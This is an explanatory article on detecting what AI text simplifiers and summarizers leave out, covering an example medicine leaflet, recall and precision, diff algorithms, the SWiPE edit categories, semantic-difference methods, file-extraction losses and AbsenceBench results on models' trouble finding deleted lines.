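# Generating reliable lists of what an AI rewriter cut from a text

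## What a list of cuts contains and what makes it reliable

Text simplification means rewriting a text in plainer language, usually for readers without the training the original requires. Summarization means rewriting it at a fraction of its length. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do both, and hospitals have begun to use them to draft summaries of patient records. Both lose some of the original content, and someone who reads only the result cannot tell what is missing. One remedy is to give the reader a short, separate list of the cuts. The original text is the *source*, the AI system's version is the *rewrite*, and a list of the source content that the rewrite no longer conveys is an *omission list*, made up of *entries*.

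Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *InfoLossQA*, call simplification inherently lossy and point out that professional editors lose detail too. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, measured this loss in Newsela, a collection of news stories that professionals rewrote for several reading levels. Crowd workers compared sentences from the simplest level with their originals. They judged that 43% of the simplified sentences had lost their main idea through deletion and another 41% had lost lesser but real content. As one would expect, the sentences that lost more were shorter. Those without their main idea were on average half as long as the originals, while those with lesser losses were about a third shorter. The workers saw one pair of sentences at a time, so they may have counted some content as lost when an editor had only moved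 it to a neighbouring sentence.

LLMs show the same tendency. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts accepted the simplified text as complete in 78% of ratings when the model simplified the full text with one prompt, and in 92% when it worked segment by segment. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* compares AI versions of medical reports with human ones. Both expert raters found the human versions more complete, but the patient representatives preferred the AI versions. Readers can evidently prefer a text without noticing or minding that it contains less.

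### A leaflet and its rewrite

An invented medicine leaflet is short enough to show every cut. The source has five sentences:

1. "Adults may take one 200 mg tablet every six hours."
2. "Do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours."
3. "Do not take it with warfarin unless your doctor has agreed."
4. "In a trial of 412 patients, 31 reported nausea, usually in the first two days."
5. "Store below 25 °C."

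Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. The rewrite has three sentences:

> "Adults can take one tablet every six hours. Do not take it with warfarin. Some people feel sick at first."

Suppose the AI system had also written "Take it with food." A reader with both texts could search the source for food, find nothing, and within seconds mark the sentence as an invention, commonly called a *hallucination*. The missing storage temperature gives the reader nothing to search for, because no word in the rewrite has to do with storage. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that every statement in a summary can have support in the source while a condition or quantity that the reader needed is absent. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR*, a study of hospital summaries, that a checker of omissions has no fixed set of claims to verify. The checker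 must instead go through the source and decide at each point whether an absence counts. This is easy with five sentences, but the records in their study averaged about 580 sentences per hospital stay.

Readers without the source are even worse off. People tend to judge from the information on the page as if it were complete, which psychologists call *omission neglect*. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions (2022)* reviews experiments in which people formed confident opinions of products from descriptions that lacked important attributes. People who knew the type of product well were more likely to notice the gap, but a patient reading a simplified leaflet rarely has that kind of expertise.

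It is less clear whether omissions are also harder to catch for trained people who are looking for them. In a preliminary study in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians who reviewed AI summaries without help found only about half of the omissions. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions and plain factual errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each. The evidence is firmer for language models. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that they had far more trouble locating removed lines than inserted ones.

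### Two judgments behind every entry

Making an omission list requires judging each piece of the source for coverage and importance. *Coverage* is whether the rewrite conveys the piece, in any wording. *Importance* is how much its loss matters to a stated reader or purpose. Bedi and colleagues combine the two by defining a true omission as a source sentence that belongs in a good summary but that the actual summary does not cover, even in paraphrase. Neither judgment determines the other. The rewrite omits the storage temperature, for example, but this matters little to a patient who will finish the packet this week in a cool house.

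Coverage requires reading the whole rewrite, because a fact removed from one place may remain in another. Fox and colleagues encountered this problem when they built test notes with known gaps. About a third of the facts in their clinical notes appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification.

Trienes and colleagues distinguish *deletion*, where source content is wholly absent from the rewrite, from *oversimplification*, where it survives only in a vaguer form that has lost part of its meaning. Roughly three quarters of the losses their annotators recorded in simplified medical abstracts were oversimplifications, which a list of deletions alone would have missed.

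Here is the leaflet's omission list, written by hand.

| Entry | Source sentence | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each tablet contains 200 mg. | 1 | Deletion |
| The daily limit is four tablets in 24 hours. | 2 | Deletion, though the six-hour interval nearly implies the limit |
| A doctor can agree to use with warfarin. | 3 | Deletion of an exception, which changes the rule |
| In a trial, 31 of 412 patients reported nausea, usually in the first two days. | 4 | Oversimplification, to "some people" and "at first" |
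| Store below 25 °C. | 5 | Deletion |

The tablet strength and the storage temperature are easy entries. A careful person could argue about the other three.

The daily limit belongs on the list of cuts, even though a reader could work it out from the six-hour interval in the rewrite. A patient who keeps to the interval will never exceed four tablets a day, but the limit exists for patients who don't, such as one who forgets the morning tablet and takes two at noon, or one in pain who takes the next tablet early. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, a review of research on drug labels, includes a study in which 23% of participants exceeded the maximum daily dose stated on the bottle. If people miss a printed limit, it seems unwise to rely on them to work one out.

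Losing the five words "unless your doctor has agreed" turns a conditional rule into an absolute one. A patient whose doctor has approved both medicines would learn from the rewritten leaflet that the combination is forbidden, and might stop taking one of them. Devaraj and colleagues found a similar real case in a licence text. The original lets the user add cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version". The simplified sentence omits that phrase, so it also permits the addition in the unmodified version, which the original implicitly forbids. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research (2025)* describes a similar danger in summaries of clinical trials, where losing a qualifier can extend a finding beyond the patients it applies to and lead a doctor to prescribe an unsuitable treatment. Such cuts are hard to classify as either omission or invention, because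 they leave a broader claim that the source doesn't support.

The rewrite still mentions nausea but no longer says how common it was. The trial's rate was 31 in 412, or 7.5%, while "some people" could equally describe 1% or 40%. This matters because common verbal descriptions led people to overestimate the risk of side effects, according to *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten randomized trials. In one study covered by *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, patients on statins (cholesterol drugs) put the risk of a "common" side effect at 34.2% on average, against 8.1% when they saw the numerical equivalent. "Some people" may mislead by a different amount than "common" does, but readers can't recover the figure from it.

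A yes-or-no test of coverage handles these cases badly. Lin and colleagues label each source sentence as absent from the summary, indirectly related to it, or directly stated in it. The middle label is for a sentence that supports a claim in the summary but adds a value, timing or method that the summary lacks. It fits both the nausea sentence and the first sentence, with its 200 mg. Their program reports only sentences labeled "absent", so it would probably miss both losses in the leaflet. Whether a list includes oversimplifications therefore depends on the rule for the middle label.

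### Complete lists and lists of the cuts that matter

The table is a complete list, and its entries add up to more text than the rewrite. The problem is worse for a long source. Trienes and colleagues considered it intractable to record all the information lost from a medical abstract, and expected that a full record would overwhelm readers anyway. They asked their annotators to imagine a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial better, and to record what might matter to that patient. Reiter is stricter in *Dont ignore omissions!*, a blog post on language generation. He uses the word "omission" only for important information, and argues that leaving out the unimportant parts may make a summary more useful.

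Unlike his definition, a complete list doesn't require anyone to guess what the reader cares about. A list of the cuts that matter is short enough to read, but it depends on such a guess. A patient who takes warfarin most needs to know about the lost exception, while a pharmacist who stocks the medicine needs the storage temperature, which the patient might not. Even with a fixed purpose, graders can disagree. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced language models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed only slightly more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With written grading rules, kappa was 0.66, though for a different pair of models and a larger set of details. A list of the cuts that matter is therefore hard to assess unless its author states the reader, the purpose and the grading rules.

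### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how good an omission list is. *Recall* is the share of real omissions that the list contains, and *precision* is the share of its entries that are real omissions. A *false alarm* is an entry for something that was not omitted.

Suppose an AI system produces this list for the leaflet: the daily limit, the nausea figures, the storage temperature, and the fact that the medicine is for adults. The last entry is a false alarm, since the rewrite opens with "Adults". The list also leaves out the tablet strength and the warfarin exception, which were both cut. It includes three of the five omissions on the hand-written list, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Three of its four entries are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 75%.

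Both numbers depend on the reference list. Someone who thinks the six-hour interval conveys the daily limit will remove the daily limit from the reference list and count it as a second false alarm. If the text is for a patient on warfarin, someone else may think only the daily limit and the exception matter, and count every other entry as wrong.

| Reference list | Real omissions | Correct entries, out of four | Recall | Precision |
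|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cuts | 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| Daily limit treated as conveyed | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Only cuts that matter to a patient on warfarin | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |

The AI system's list is the same in every row, so a published score for a method of listing omissions means little without the rules used to build the reference.

Recall alone is easy to inflate because, as Fu and colleagues note, a model could reach perfect recall by copying out the entire original. If the leaflet is divided into nine facts and the rewrite lost five of them, a list of all nine has a recall of 100% but a precision of 5/9, or 56%. A reader given that list might as well read the source. Neither recall nor precision accounts for importance. In the flawed list, leaving out the tablet strength lowers recall as much as leaving out the warfarin exception.

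The same words have a second use in this field, which can cause confusion. Devaraj and colleagues use recall to measure the rewrite itself, defining it as the fraction of the source's content that survives simplification. The leaflet's rewrite scores 4/9 on that measure, whatever list accompanies it.

### Ways to produce the list

There are three ways to produce an omission list. A program can compare the two texts and report the words or sentences that differ. A system can go through the source piece by piece, by sentence or by *atomic claim* (a short statement of one fact), and check whether the rewrite conveys each piece. Or a language model can write the list, whether it is the model that made the rewrite or another one. On the leaflet, a word-by-word comparison would catch the lost "200 mg" every time, but it would also report the harmless change from "may" to "can". A piece-by-piece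 check would find the lost exception if it treated the exception as a separate claim, but might miss it if it checked the warfarin sentence as a whole. A model that writes the list directly can give the reader entries in plain language, but its list is itself a summary and can also leave things out.

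## Comparing the two texts by program: diff and the SWiPE edit records

A *diff* program compares two versions of a text without any knowledge of language. It splits both texts into units, usually lines or words, and finds the longest series of units that occurs in both in the same order. It then reports the rest of the first text as removed and the rest of the second as added. If the texts are a source and its rewrite, the removed part is a rough omission list.

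### How diff finds the changes

The shared series is the *longest common subsequence*. A subsequence keeps the order of a text but may skip units, so "Adults take one tablet" is a subsequence of the leaflet's first sentence and "one tablet Adults take" is not.

Keeping as many words as possible is the same as making as few edits as possible, and the edits are easier to count. Let D(i, j) be the smallest number of removals and additions that turns the first i words of the source into the first j words of the rewrite. Getting from i words to none takes i removals, and getting from none to j words takes j additions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

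- If word i of the source and word j of the rewrite are the same, D(i, j) = D(i − 1, j − 1).
- If they differ, D(i, j) = 1 + the smaller of D(i − 1, j) and D(i, j − 1).

The tutorial *Wavefront alignments and the Myers edit distance algorithm* gives a version with a third option, swapping one character for another, which counts as one edit. Diff lacks this option, so it shows a swap as one removal and one addition. Here are the values for the first three words of the leaflet, with the source across the top and the rewrite down the side.

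| | (start) | Adults | may | take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Adults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| can | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| take | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, which is two edits (removing "may" and adding "can"). The program finds these edits by tracing back through the cells that led to that value.

Filling in the whole table takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths, which is slow for long files. Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, found a way to avoid filling in most of it. He treats a list of edits as a path across the table from the top left corner to the bottom right. A step to the right removes a source word, and a step down adds a rewrite word. A diagonal step keeps a word and doesn't count as an edit, but it is possible only where the two words match. The shortest list of edits is the path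 with the fewest steps right and down. If the texts have N and M words, and the path makes D edits and keeps L words, then D + 2L = N + M, so the path with the fewest edits also keeps the most words.

The search starts by following the diagonal for as long as the texts match. It then finds how far it can get with one edit, then with two, and so on. It stores only the furthest point reached on each diagonal of the grid, and stops when a path reaches the far corner. The work grows at most with (N + M) × D, so the algorithm is fast when there are few edits. Myers expected this to be the usual case, as when a programmer checks recent changes to a file. His algorithm became the basis of a new version of the Unix diff program, and a variant that needed less memory compared two sequences of 1.5 million bytes in under two minutes on a 1980s computer. Diff is therefore fast enough for rewritten prose,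 but its assumption that the two texts are nearly the same is a problem.

### Diff on the leaflet

The leaflet's first sentence has ten words and its rewrite has eight. They share the seven words "Adults", "take", "one", "tablet", "every", "six" and "hours", so the formula gives 10 + 8 − 14 = 4 edits. Diff lists "may", "200" and "mg" as removed and "can" as added. It doesn't distinguish the lost dose from the stylistic change of "may" to "can", but a reader can still do so easily because the two sentences are so similar.

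Diff is less useful for sentence 4. The source has fifteen words ("In a trial of 412 patients, 31 reported nausea, usually in the first two days") and the rewrite has six ("Some people feel sick at first"). They share only the word "first", and that match is partly accidental, since the source uses it to count days and the rewrite uses it in the phrase "at first". Diff reports fourteen words removed and five added, which is correct as a word count but amounts to printing both sentences in full. The output doesn't show that the rewrite kept the nausea, as "feel sick", but dropped the rate.

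New trouble appears when the program compares the whole leaflet at once. If it ignores punctuation when matching words, Myers's algorithm reports five removed stretches:

| Removed text | What it holds |
|---|---|
| "may" | No loss, since the rewrite has "can" |
| "200 mg" | The tablet strength |
| "more than four tablets in 24 hours. Do not take" | The daily limit and the start of the warfarin sentence |
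| "unless your doctor has agreed. In a trial of 412 patients, 31 reported nausea, usually in the" | The warfarin exception and most of the nausea sentence |
| "two days. Store below 25 °C." | The end of the nausea sentence and the storage temperature |

The hand-written list also has five cuts, but only "200 mg" corresponds to exactly one of them. The third stretch looks odd because sentences 2 and 3 both begin with "Do not take", while the rewrite has those words only once. The search takes the first match it finds, so it pairs them with sentence 2, which the rewrite dropped. Pairing them with sentence 3 would have kept just as many words. The Go Authors (2022), who develop the Go programming language, note in their diff code that two texts may have many longest common subsequences. The program determines which one the reader sees.

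Comparing larger units doesn't help. With one sentence per line, a line-by-line diff finds no lines in common, because even the warfarin sentence has lost its ending. It therefore reports all five source sentences as removed.

It helps to pair the sentences first and compare words only within each pair. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, describes this as the standard order: split both texts into units, match the units, then look for differences. If the leaflet's sentences were aligned correctly, sentences 2 and 5 would have no match, so each would become a separate, clean entry. The warfarin pair would yield exactly "unless your doctor has agreed", but the nausea pair would be as unreadable as before. The alignment can also go wrong, for instance by matching the daily limit to the warfarin sentence because both open the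 same way. Lan and colleagues warn that such early errors carry through to every later step.

A diff program is guaranteed to report every source word outside the common subsequence and to give the same report on every run. Language models offer neither guarantee, and Fu and colleagues found them unreliable even at naming whole deleted lines, which diff does exactly. This makes diff a very good check on a contract or licence that an AI system was supposed to leave almost untouched.

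The guarantees apply to strings of characters, while an omission list is about content. Lan and colleagues point out that string matching mixes different kinds of edits together and fails to capture paraphrase and moved text. For example, if the rewrite had opened with the warfarin warning, diff could have reported the warning as removed from one place and added in another. Diff also can't detect that the six-hour interval nearly implies the daily limit. It can also miss a change in meaning when no words are removed. If an AI system had changed the last sentence to "Do not store below 25 °C", it would have reversed the instruction, but a diff that ignores capital letters would list no removed words.

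### Sorting raw differences into edits: SWiPE

*SWiPE* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) adds a layer of interpretation to the string comparison. It pairs articles from English Wikipedia with their counterparts in Simple English Wikipedia, which volunteers write in plainer language. Full articles change often, so the current version may differ a lot from the one the editor simplified. The team therefore searched 22 million past revisions for the best match to each simple page. This produced 145,161 pairs of article introductions. A program then turned each pair into a sequence of unchanged, inserted and removed text, much as diff does.

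Three active editors of Simple English Wikipedia and a fourth annotator with a background in linguistics went through about 5,000 of these pairs. They grouped the insertions and removals and assigned each group to one of 19 categories. On average, they combined 15 of these operations into about eight edits. An operation could belong to several groups, so a passage that an editor had moved and shortened could count as a reordering and a deletion. But the annotators could not split an operation, so the leaflet's fourth stretch, with the warfarin exception and most of the nausea sentence, would have stayed in one piece.

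The categories distinguish types of edits that diff reports the same way. A *semantic deletion* removes information, while a *syntactic deletion* only tightens the wording. A *lexical edit* swaps a difficult word or phrase for an easier one. A *specific-to-general* edit replaces a detail with a broader description, such as a city with its country. This category is the closest match to oversimplification. The table shows how often the annotators used five of the categories and how well they agreed, measured by kappa. The last column gives the best automatic classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

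| Category | Leaflet example | Labelled edits | Agreement between annotators | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic deletion | "200 mg" | 12,928 | 0.83 | 87.8 |
| Lexical edit | "may" to "can" | about 6,800 | 0.62 | 70.4 |
| Reordering | None | 2,379 | 0.50 | 51.1 |
| Syntactic deletion | None | 1,889 | 0.47 | 54.0 |
| Specific-to-general | "31" of "412 patients" to "some people" | 332 | 0.25 | 17.2 |

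Semantic deletions were by far the most common edit. They made up about 30% of all edits and occurred in 77% of the annotated pairs, although the simple versions were on average only 13% shorter than the originals. But they accounted for only 54% of the raw removals. Most of the other 46% came from edits such as rewording, reordering and changes of format. If each removal counted as an entry, an omission list of everything a diff program struck out would therefore have had a precision of just over half on these pages.

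The best classifier was a modestly sized language model that Laban and colleagues trained on the annotations to group and label the operations in one pass. Its F1 over all categories was 70.6, and it reproduced 65% of the annotators' groups exactly. Its F1 on semantic deletions was 87.8. Labelling every removal a semantic deletion would give an F1 of roughly 70, because it would find nearly all the real ones with a precision of about 54%. The classifier's higher score means that it discards many of diff's false alarms. It is also fast, processing about 19 texts per second on one graphics processor.

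The classifier is weak at detecting wording that has become vaguer. Annotators found specific-to-general edits in 5.7% of the texts they read, but the classifier found them in only 0.8% of the whole collection. It had only 332 examples to learn from, and the annotators agreed poorly on them. Most of the losses that Trienes and colleagues recorded in medical texts were oversimplifications, so a tool that detects deletions well but oversimplifications poorly could miss most of the information that patients lose. The two collections are not directly comparable, though, because Wikipedia editors make different changes from a language model and the two teams defined their categories differently.

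SWiPE labels also don't indicate how important an edit is. Removing a birthplace and removing a safety warning can both be labeled as semantic deletions. The labels have proved more useful for studying simplification systems than for informing readers. For example, *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) marks the inserted and deleted spans in a model's output, uses a classifier to label each one, and compares the result with the edits in a human version.

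### Looking for differences in meaning

SWiPE still starts from literal differences in wording. Another line of research skips that step and tries to mark the words that differ in meaning. Vamvas and Sennrich describe this task in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents* (2023) and call it *recognition of semantic differences*. Every word in both texts gets a score for how far its meaning diverges from the other text, rather than a yes-or-no label.

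Their best method, DiffAlign, uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It compares that list with the list for every word in the other text and subtracts the highest similarity from 1 to get the word's score. This is a soft version of diff that ignores word order. On the leaflet, "nausea" should score low because "sick" is close to it, and "412" should score high because nothing in the rewrite resembles it. The method can find a match anywhere, so it has no special difficulty with text that has moved, but it can also find matches for words in a deleted sentence. In the deleted sentence about the daily limit, "tablets" and "hours" both have near matches in the first sentence of the rewrite, so the method would probably flag only parts of the sentence, even though all of it is gone.

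*Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) tested several approaches on 1,000 pairs of English sentences. In each pair, the second sentence was a copy of the first with one or more phrases changed, and about half of the changed phrases kept their meaning. One baseline, which was close to diff, flagged every word that did not appear in the other sentence. The scores are again F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

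| Method | Pairs that differ in meaning | Pairs with the same meaning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every word absent from the other sentence | 0.542 | 0.003 | 0.311 |
| Flag nothing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Small model trained on the task | 0.574 | 0.838 | 0.690 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 0.640 | 0.895 | 0.750 |

The literal comparison did nearly as well as the trained language model on pairs whose meaning had changed, but it was wrong on almost every pair where only the wording had changed. Over all pairs, it did worse than flagging nothing. The model's advantage was mainly that it didn't flag paraphrases. Simplification is largely rewording, so a diff of a simplified text will produce many false alarms.

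We can learn little about deletions from these figures, because every changed phrase in the data had a counterpart in the other sentence. Lozano and colleagues leave phrases that appear in only one of the sentences for future work. They also consider all the methods too weak for practical use, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and current models may well do better.

*SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) does include deletions, and uses real documents. The Swiss government publishes its web pages in several languages, and the versions don't always agree. For instance, one German page has a paragraph on how smartphones will transmit a caller's position to the emergency services, and the English version lacks it. Human annotators compared 224 English pages with their German, French and Italian versions and rated each difference from 1 (a minor detail) to 5 (completely different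 content). They marked 10 to 17% of the words as different.

The team used rank correlation to measure how closely each system's scores followed the human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. They also ran the systems on an older test set, which a program had assembled from annotated single sentences.

| System | Assembled test set | Government pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 41 to 43 | 1 to 6 |
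| GPT-4o-mini trained on the assembled data | 78 to 82 | 1 to 5 |
| DiffAlign, best version for each language | 46 to 48 | 12 to 26 |
| Second human annotator | Not measured | 44 to 65 |

The trained model did best on the assembled texts, but its results on real texts had almost no relation to the human ratings. Prompted models marked too few differences, especially towards the end of a document, and sometimes returned the wrong number of scores. DiffAlign was less accurate than the trained model on the easy data but did better on the government pages.

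The results show that success on artificially altered texts is weak evidence of success on real ones. They don't show that today's models would fail on a medicine leaflet, because comparing texts across languages is harder than comparing a text with its simplified version in the same language, and GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared. People can also disagree considerably about where two texts differ, even when they follow the same written guidelines. Two annotators compared the same 25 English and German pages, and one marked 348 stretches while the other marked 139.

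### Text that never reaches the comparison

The source text that all of these methods compare may already be incomplete. When an AI system accepts a Word file, a separate program called an *extractor* usually pulls out the text first, and the system works from that text instead of the page a person would see. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. He placed a unique string in each part of a file that can hold text, ran the extractor with its default settings, and searched the output for the strings.

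The three formats have 12 kinds of location where at least one extractor dropped visible text, eight of them in Word files. Of the six Word extractors, python-docx and unstructured each dropped text from six kinds of location, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Apache Tika, the most complete, dropped text from one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT don't document how they extract text, so users can't easily look up which parts of a file reach the model.

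Many Word files have text in the locations at risk. In a sample of 1,000 files, mostly from government sources, Li found text in the footers of 56%, the headers of 24%, the footnotes of 13% and the text boxes of 12%. A footer often holds only a page number or a file name, so losing it usually does no harm. Losing footnotes is more worrying, since writers use them for exceptions and conditions.

Suppose the leaflet is a Word file with "Store below 25 °C" in the footer, and the extractor skips footers. The AI system receives four sentences and simplifies them. Diff then compares the same four sentences with the rewrite. Even if it lists every cut from the extracted text, it can't list the storage temperature, which a patient would see in the original file. Any other method that relies on the extracted text would miss it too.

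Extraction can also alter content without removing it. Li stored the number 1,000,000 in a spreadsheet cell with a format that displays it as $1,000, a common way to show figures in thousands. Six of the seven extractors for Excel returned 1,000,000. A faithful rewrite of the extracted text would then contain an amount that the human reader never saw, and comparing the two texts would not reveal the discrepancy.

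The safest source for an omission list is therefore the document as it appears on the page. Where that is impractical, comparing the outputs of two extractors would reveal many of the passages that one of them missed. Diff suits this job because the two outputs should be almost identical, so any paragraph found in only one will stand out. Some of those paragraphs will be false alarms, since extractors also pick up text hidden on the page. Apache Tika lost the least of the visible text in Word files but also picked up the most hidden text.

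## AbsenceBench: asking a model which lines were removed

If an AI system deletes a line and leaves the rest of a text alone, diff will always find the deletion. Many people would instead paste both texts into a chatbot and ask what is missing. Fu and colleagues built AbsenceBench in June 2025 to measure how well that works. A model receives an original and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, and has to list what is missing. The copy is otherwise identical, so the model doesn't have to recognize paraphrases or judge importance.

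*Attention Overflow* (2024) describes an earlier test of this kind. A model gets a scrambled set with one member missing, such as "5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, 4", and must name the missing one (here, 2). To do this, it must recall or infer the full set. AbsenceBench supplies the full original text, so a model can find every answer by comparing it with the edited version.

### Three kinds of text and one score

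The benchmark has 4,302 test cases. The poems come from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and run from 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation of the poem and tells the model to list the lines the student missed. The number sequences are artificial. For example, the original might contain 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy 117, 125, 129.

The third kind of text is code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Each change is a diff, with a plus or minus in front of every added or removed line and unchanged lines around them for context. Fu and colleagues deleted only marked lines that occur once in the change, so each case has a single correct answer. Across all three kinds, the original and the copy together average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far less than these models can accept.

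A missing line counts as found only if the model's answer contains it exactly. The score is again F1, calculated from precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a model doesn't earn a high score by copying out the whole original, even though that guarantees perfect recall. On a 200-line poem that has lost 20 lines, copying everything would give a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18%.

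### How the models of 2025 did

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them both with and without *reasoning*, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows some of their F1 scores, in percent.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
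| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

No model scored above 40% on code changes. On poems, Mixtral would have done better by copying out the original.

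Reasoning raised Gemini's average score by only 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, a relative gain of about 8%, and added about 8,000 tokens per case, nearly three times the length of the average document. Gemini wrote 5.7 tokens of reasoning for every token of the original. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rebuilding the document in their reasoning to find the gaps, which is slower and more expensive than running diff. DeepSeek-R1 scored poorly even with reasoning.

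Models also scored lower on longer poems, even at lengths where they have no trouble finding a piece of text that is present. In a follow-up test, Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1% when the instructions came after the two texts instead of before them. It is therefore better to put the question before the texts when asking a chatbot which lines were removed.

The most surprising result was that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, in a set of cases where the share of deleted lines varied from zero to a half. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy deletion often removes several lines in a row, which a model can copy out in one run, while scattered single deletions force it to stop and start.

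The way the score is calculated may explain part of this. Suppose a model always finds 80% of the deleted lines and wrongly lists 5% of the lines that are still there. If a 200-line poem has lost 100 lines, the model lists 80 correct lines and 5 wrong ones, for an F1 of 86%. If the poem has lost only 20, the model lists 16 correct lines and 9 wrong ones, and F1 drops to 71%, although the model is no worse at judging any single line. The list is still less useful to a reader, because more than a third of its entries are now false alarms. A model's list is therefore least reliable when an AI system has barely cut the text, which is also when a reader is least likely to suspect a deletion.

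### Removed lines and inserted lines

Fu and colleagues tested whether deletions are harder to identify than insertions by giving three of the models copies with lines added at the same rate instead of removed. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and between 86% and 97% on code changes. Across both kinds of text, their average score was 56.9 points higher than for deletions.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the extra lines were about Harry Potter and the prompts told the models so. A model can spot a line about Harry Potter in an old poem or a piece of software without checking the original. A fairer test would have inserted lines by the same poet, which a model could identify only by checking the original. The gap is so large that some of it would probably remain in such a test, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

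### The attention-gap hypothesis

Fu and colleagues trace the difficulty to *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer (the design behind most language models) draws on earlier text. Each token has a *key*, a list of numbers that works like a label, and a *value*, another list that holds content. When the model needs information, it forms a *query* q and compares it with the key k of every token so far. Leaving out a scaling factor, token i receives the weight

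wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

and the model takes the average of the values with these weights. The better a key matches the query, the more its token contributes.

A query for text that doesn't belong can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy for a query to match. Fu and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation in the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, but in the discussion they present it as an initial hypothesis.

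AbsenceBench tested whether models do better when they have something to attend to at each gap. It replaced each deleted line with either ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets. The table gives average F1 over the three kinds of text.

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Ten underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
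| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The average relative gain was 35.7%, or about 16 points. The hypothesis predicts this gain, but so do other explanations. A marker shows where a line is missing, so the model only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy the one after it. The markers also show how many lines to list, which should reduce false alarms. They would also help a person who did badly at this task for a different reason, such as losing their place.

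The scores with markers are also hard to explain with this hypothesis alone. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 52% even when every gap was labeled, so it must have some other difficulty. Fox and colleagues, who found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes, point out that markers are no use as a remedy because anyone who could place them would already know where the omissions are.

The most direct objection comes from an anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, who pointed out that the deleted lines do have keys, because the model also receives the original. The commenter suggested that a transformer could use them by averaging the values over the original and over the copy, subtracting one average from the other, and looking for tokens in the original that resemble the difference. Insertions need the same steps with the subtraction reversed. On this view, models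 that find insertions but miss deletions do so because they lack training examples, not because of their design.

Another commenter in the same discussion agreed with the hypothesis, arguing that an omission can be anything in the text, so the model has to compare the two whole texts, and it can run only a limited number of lookups at once. The sketch also looks fragile on a long poem, where one missing line barely changes the average. But it shows that the task isn't impossible just because the missing text has no keys in the copy. The model has to search the copy for what is in the original and detect when a search fails, which is harder than spotting something odd.

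*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) provides some evidence that length is not the whole problem. A model reviewed answer keys with planted mistakes while it had the full list of 15 candidate words and an exact rule for which ones belonged. It caught wrongly included words at a rate well above its false-alarm rate, but its detection rate for missing words was indistinguishable from the false-alarm rate. As in AbsenceBench, every missing item was in view, and here the model had only a short list to check. This fits the idea that models don't search systematically unless something prompts them to, but it doesn't show whether attention or training is the cause.

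### A rerun with a newer model

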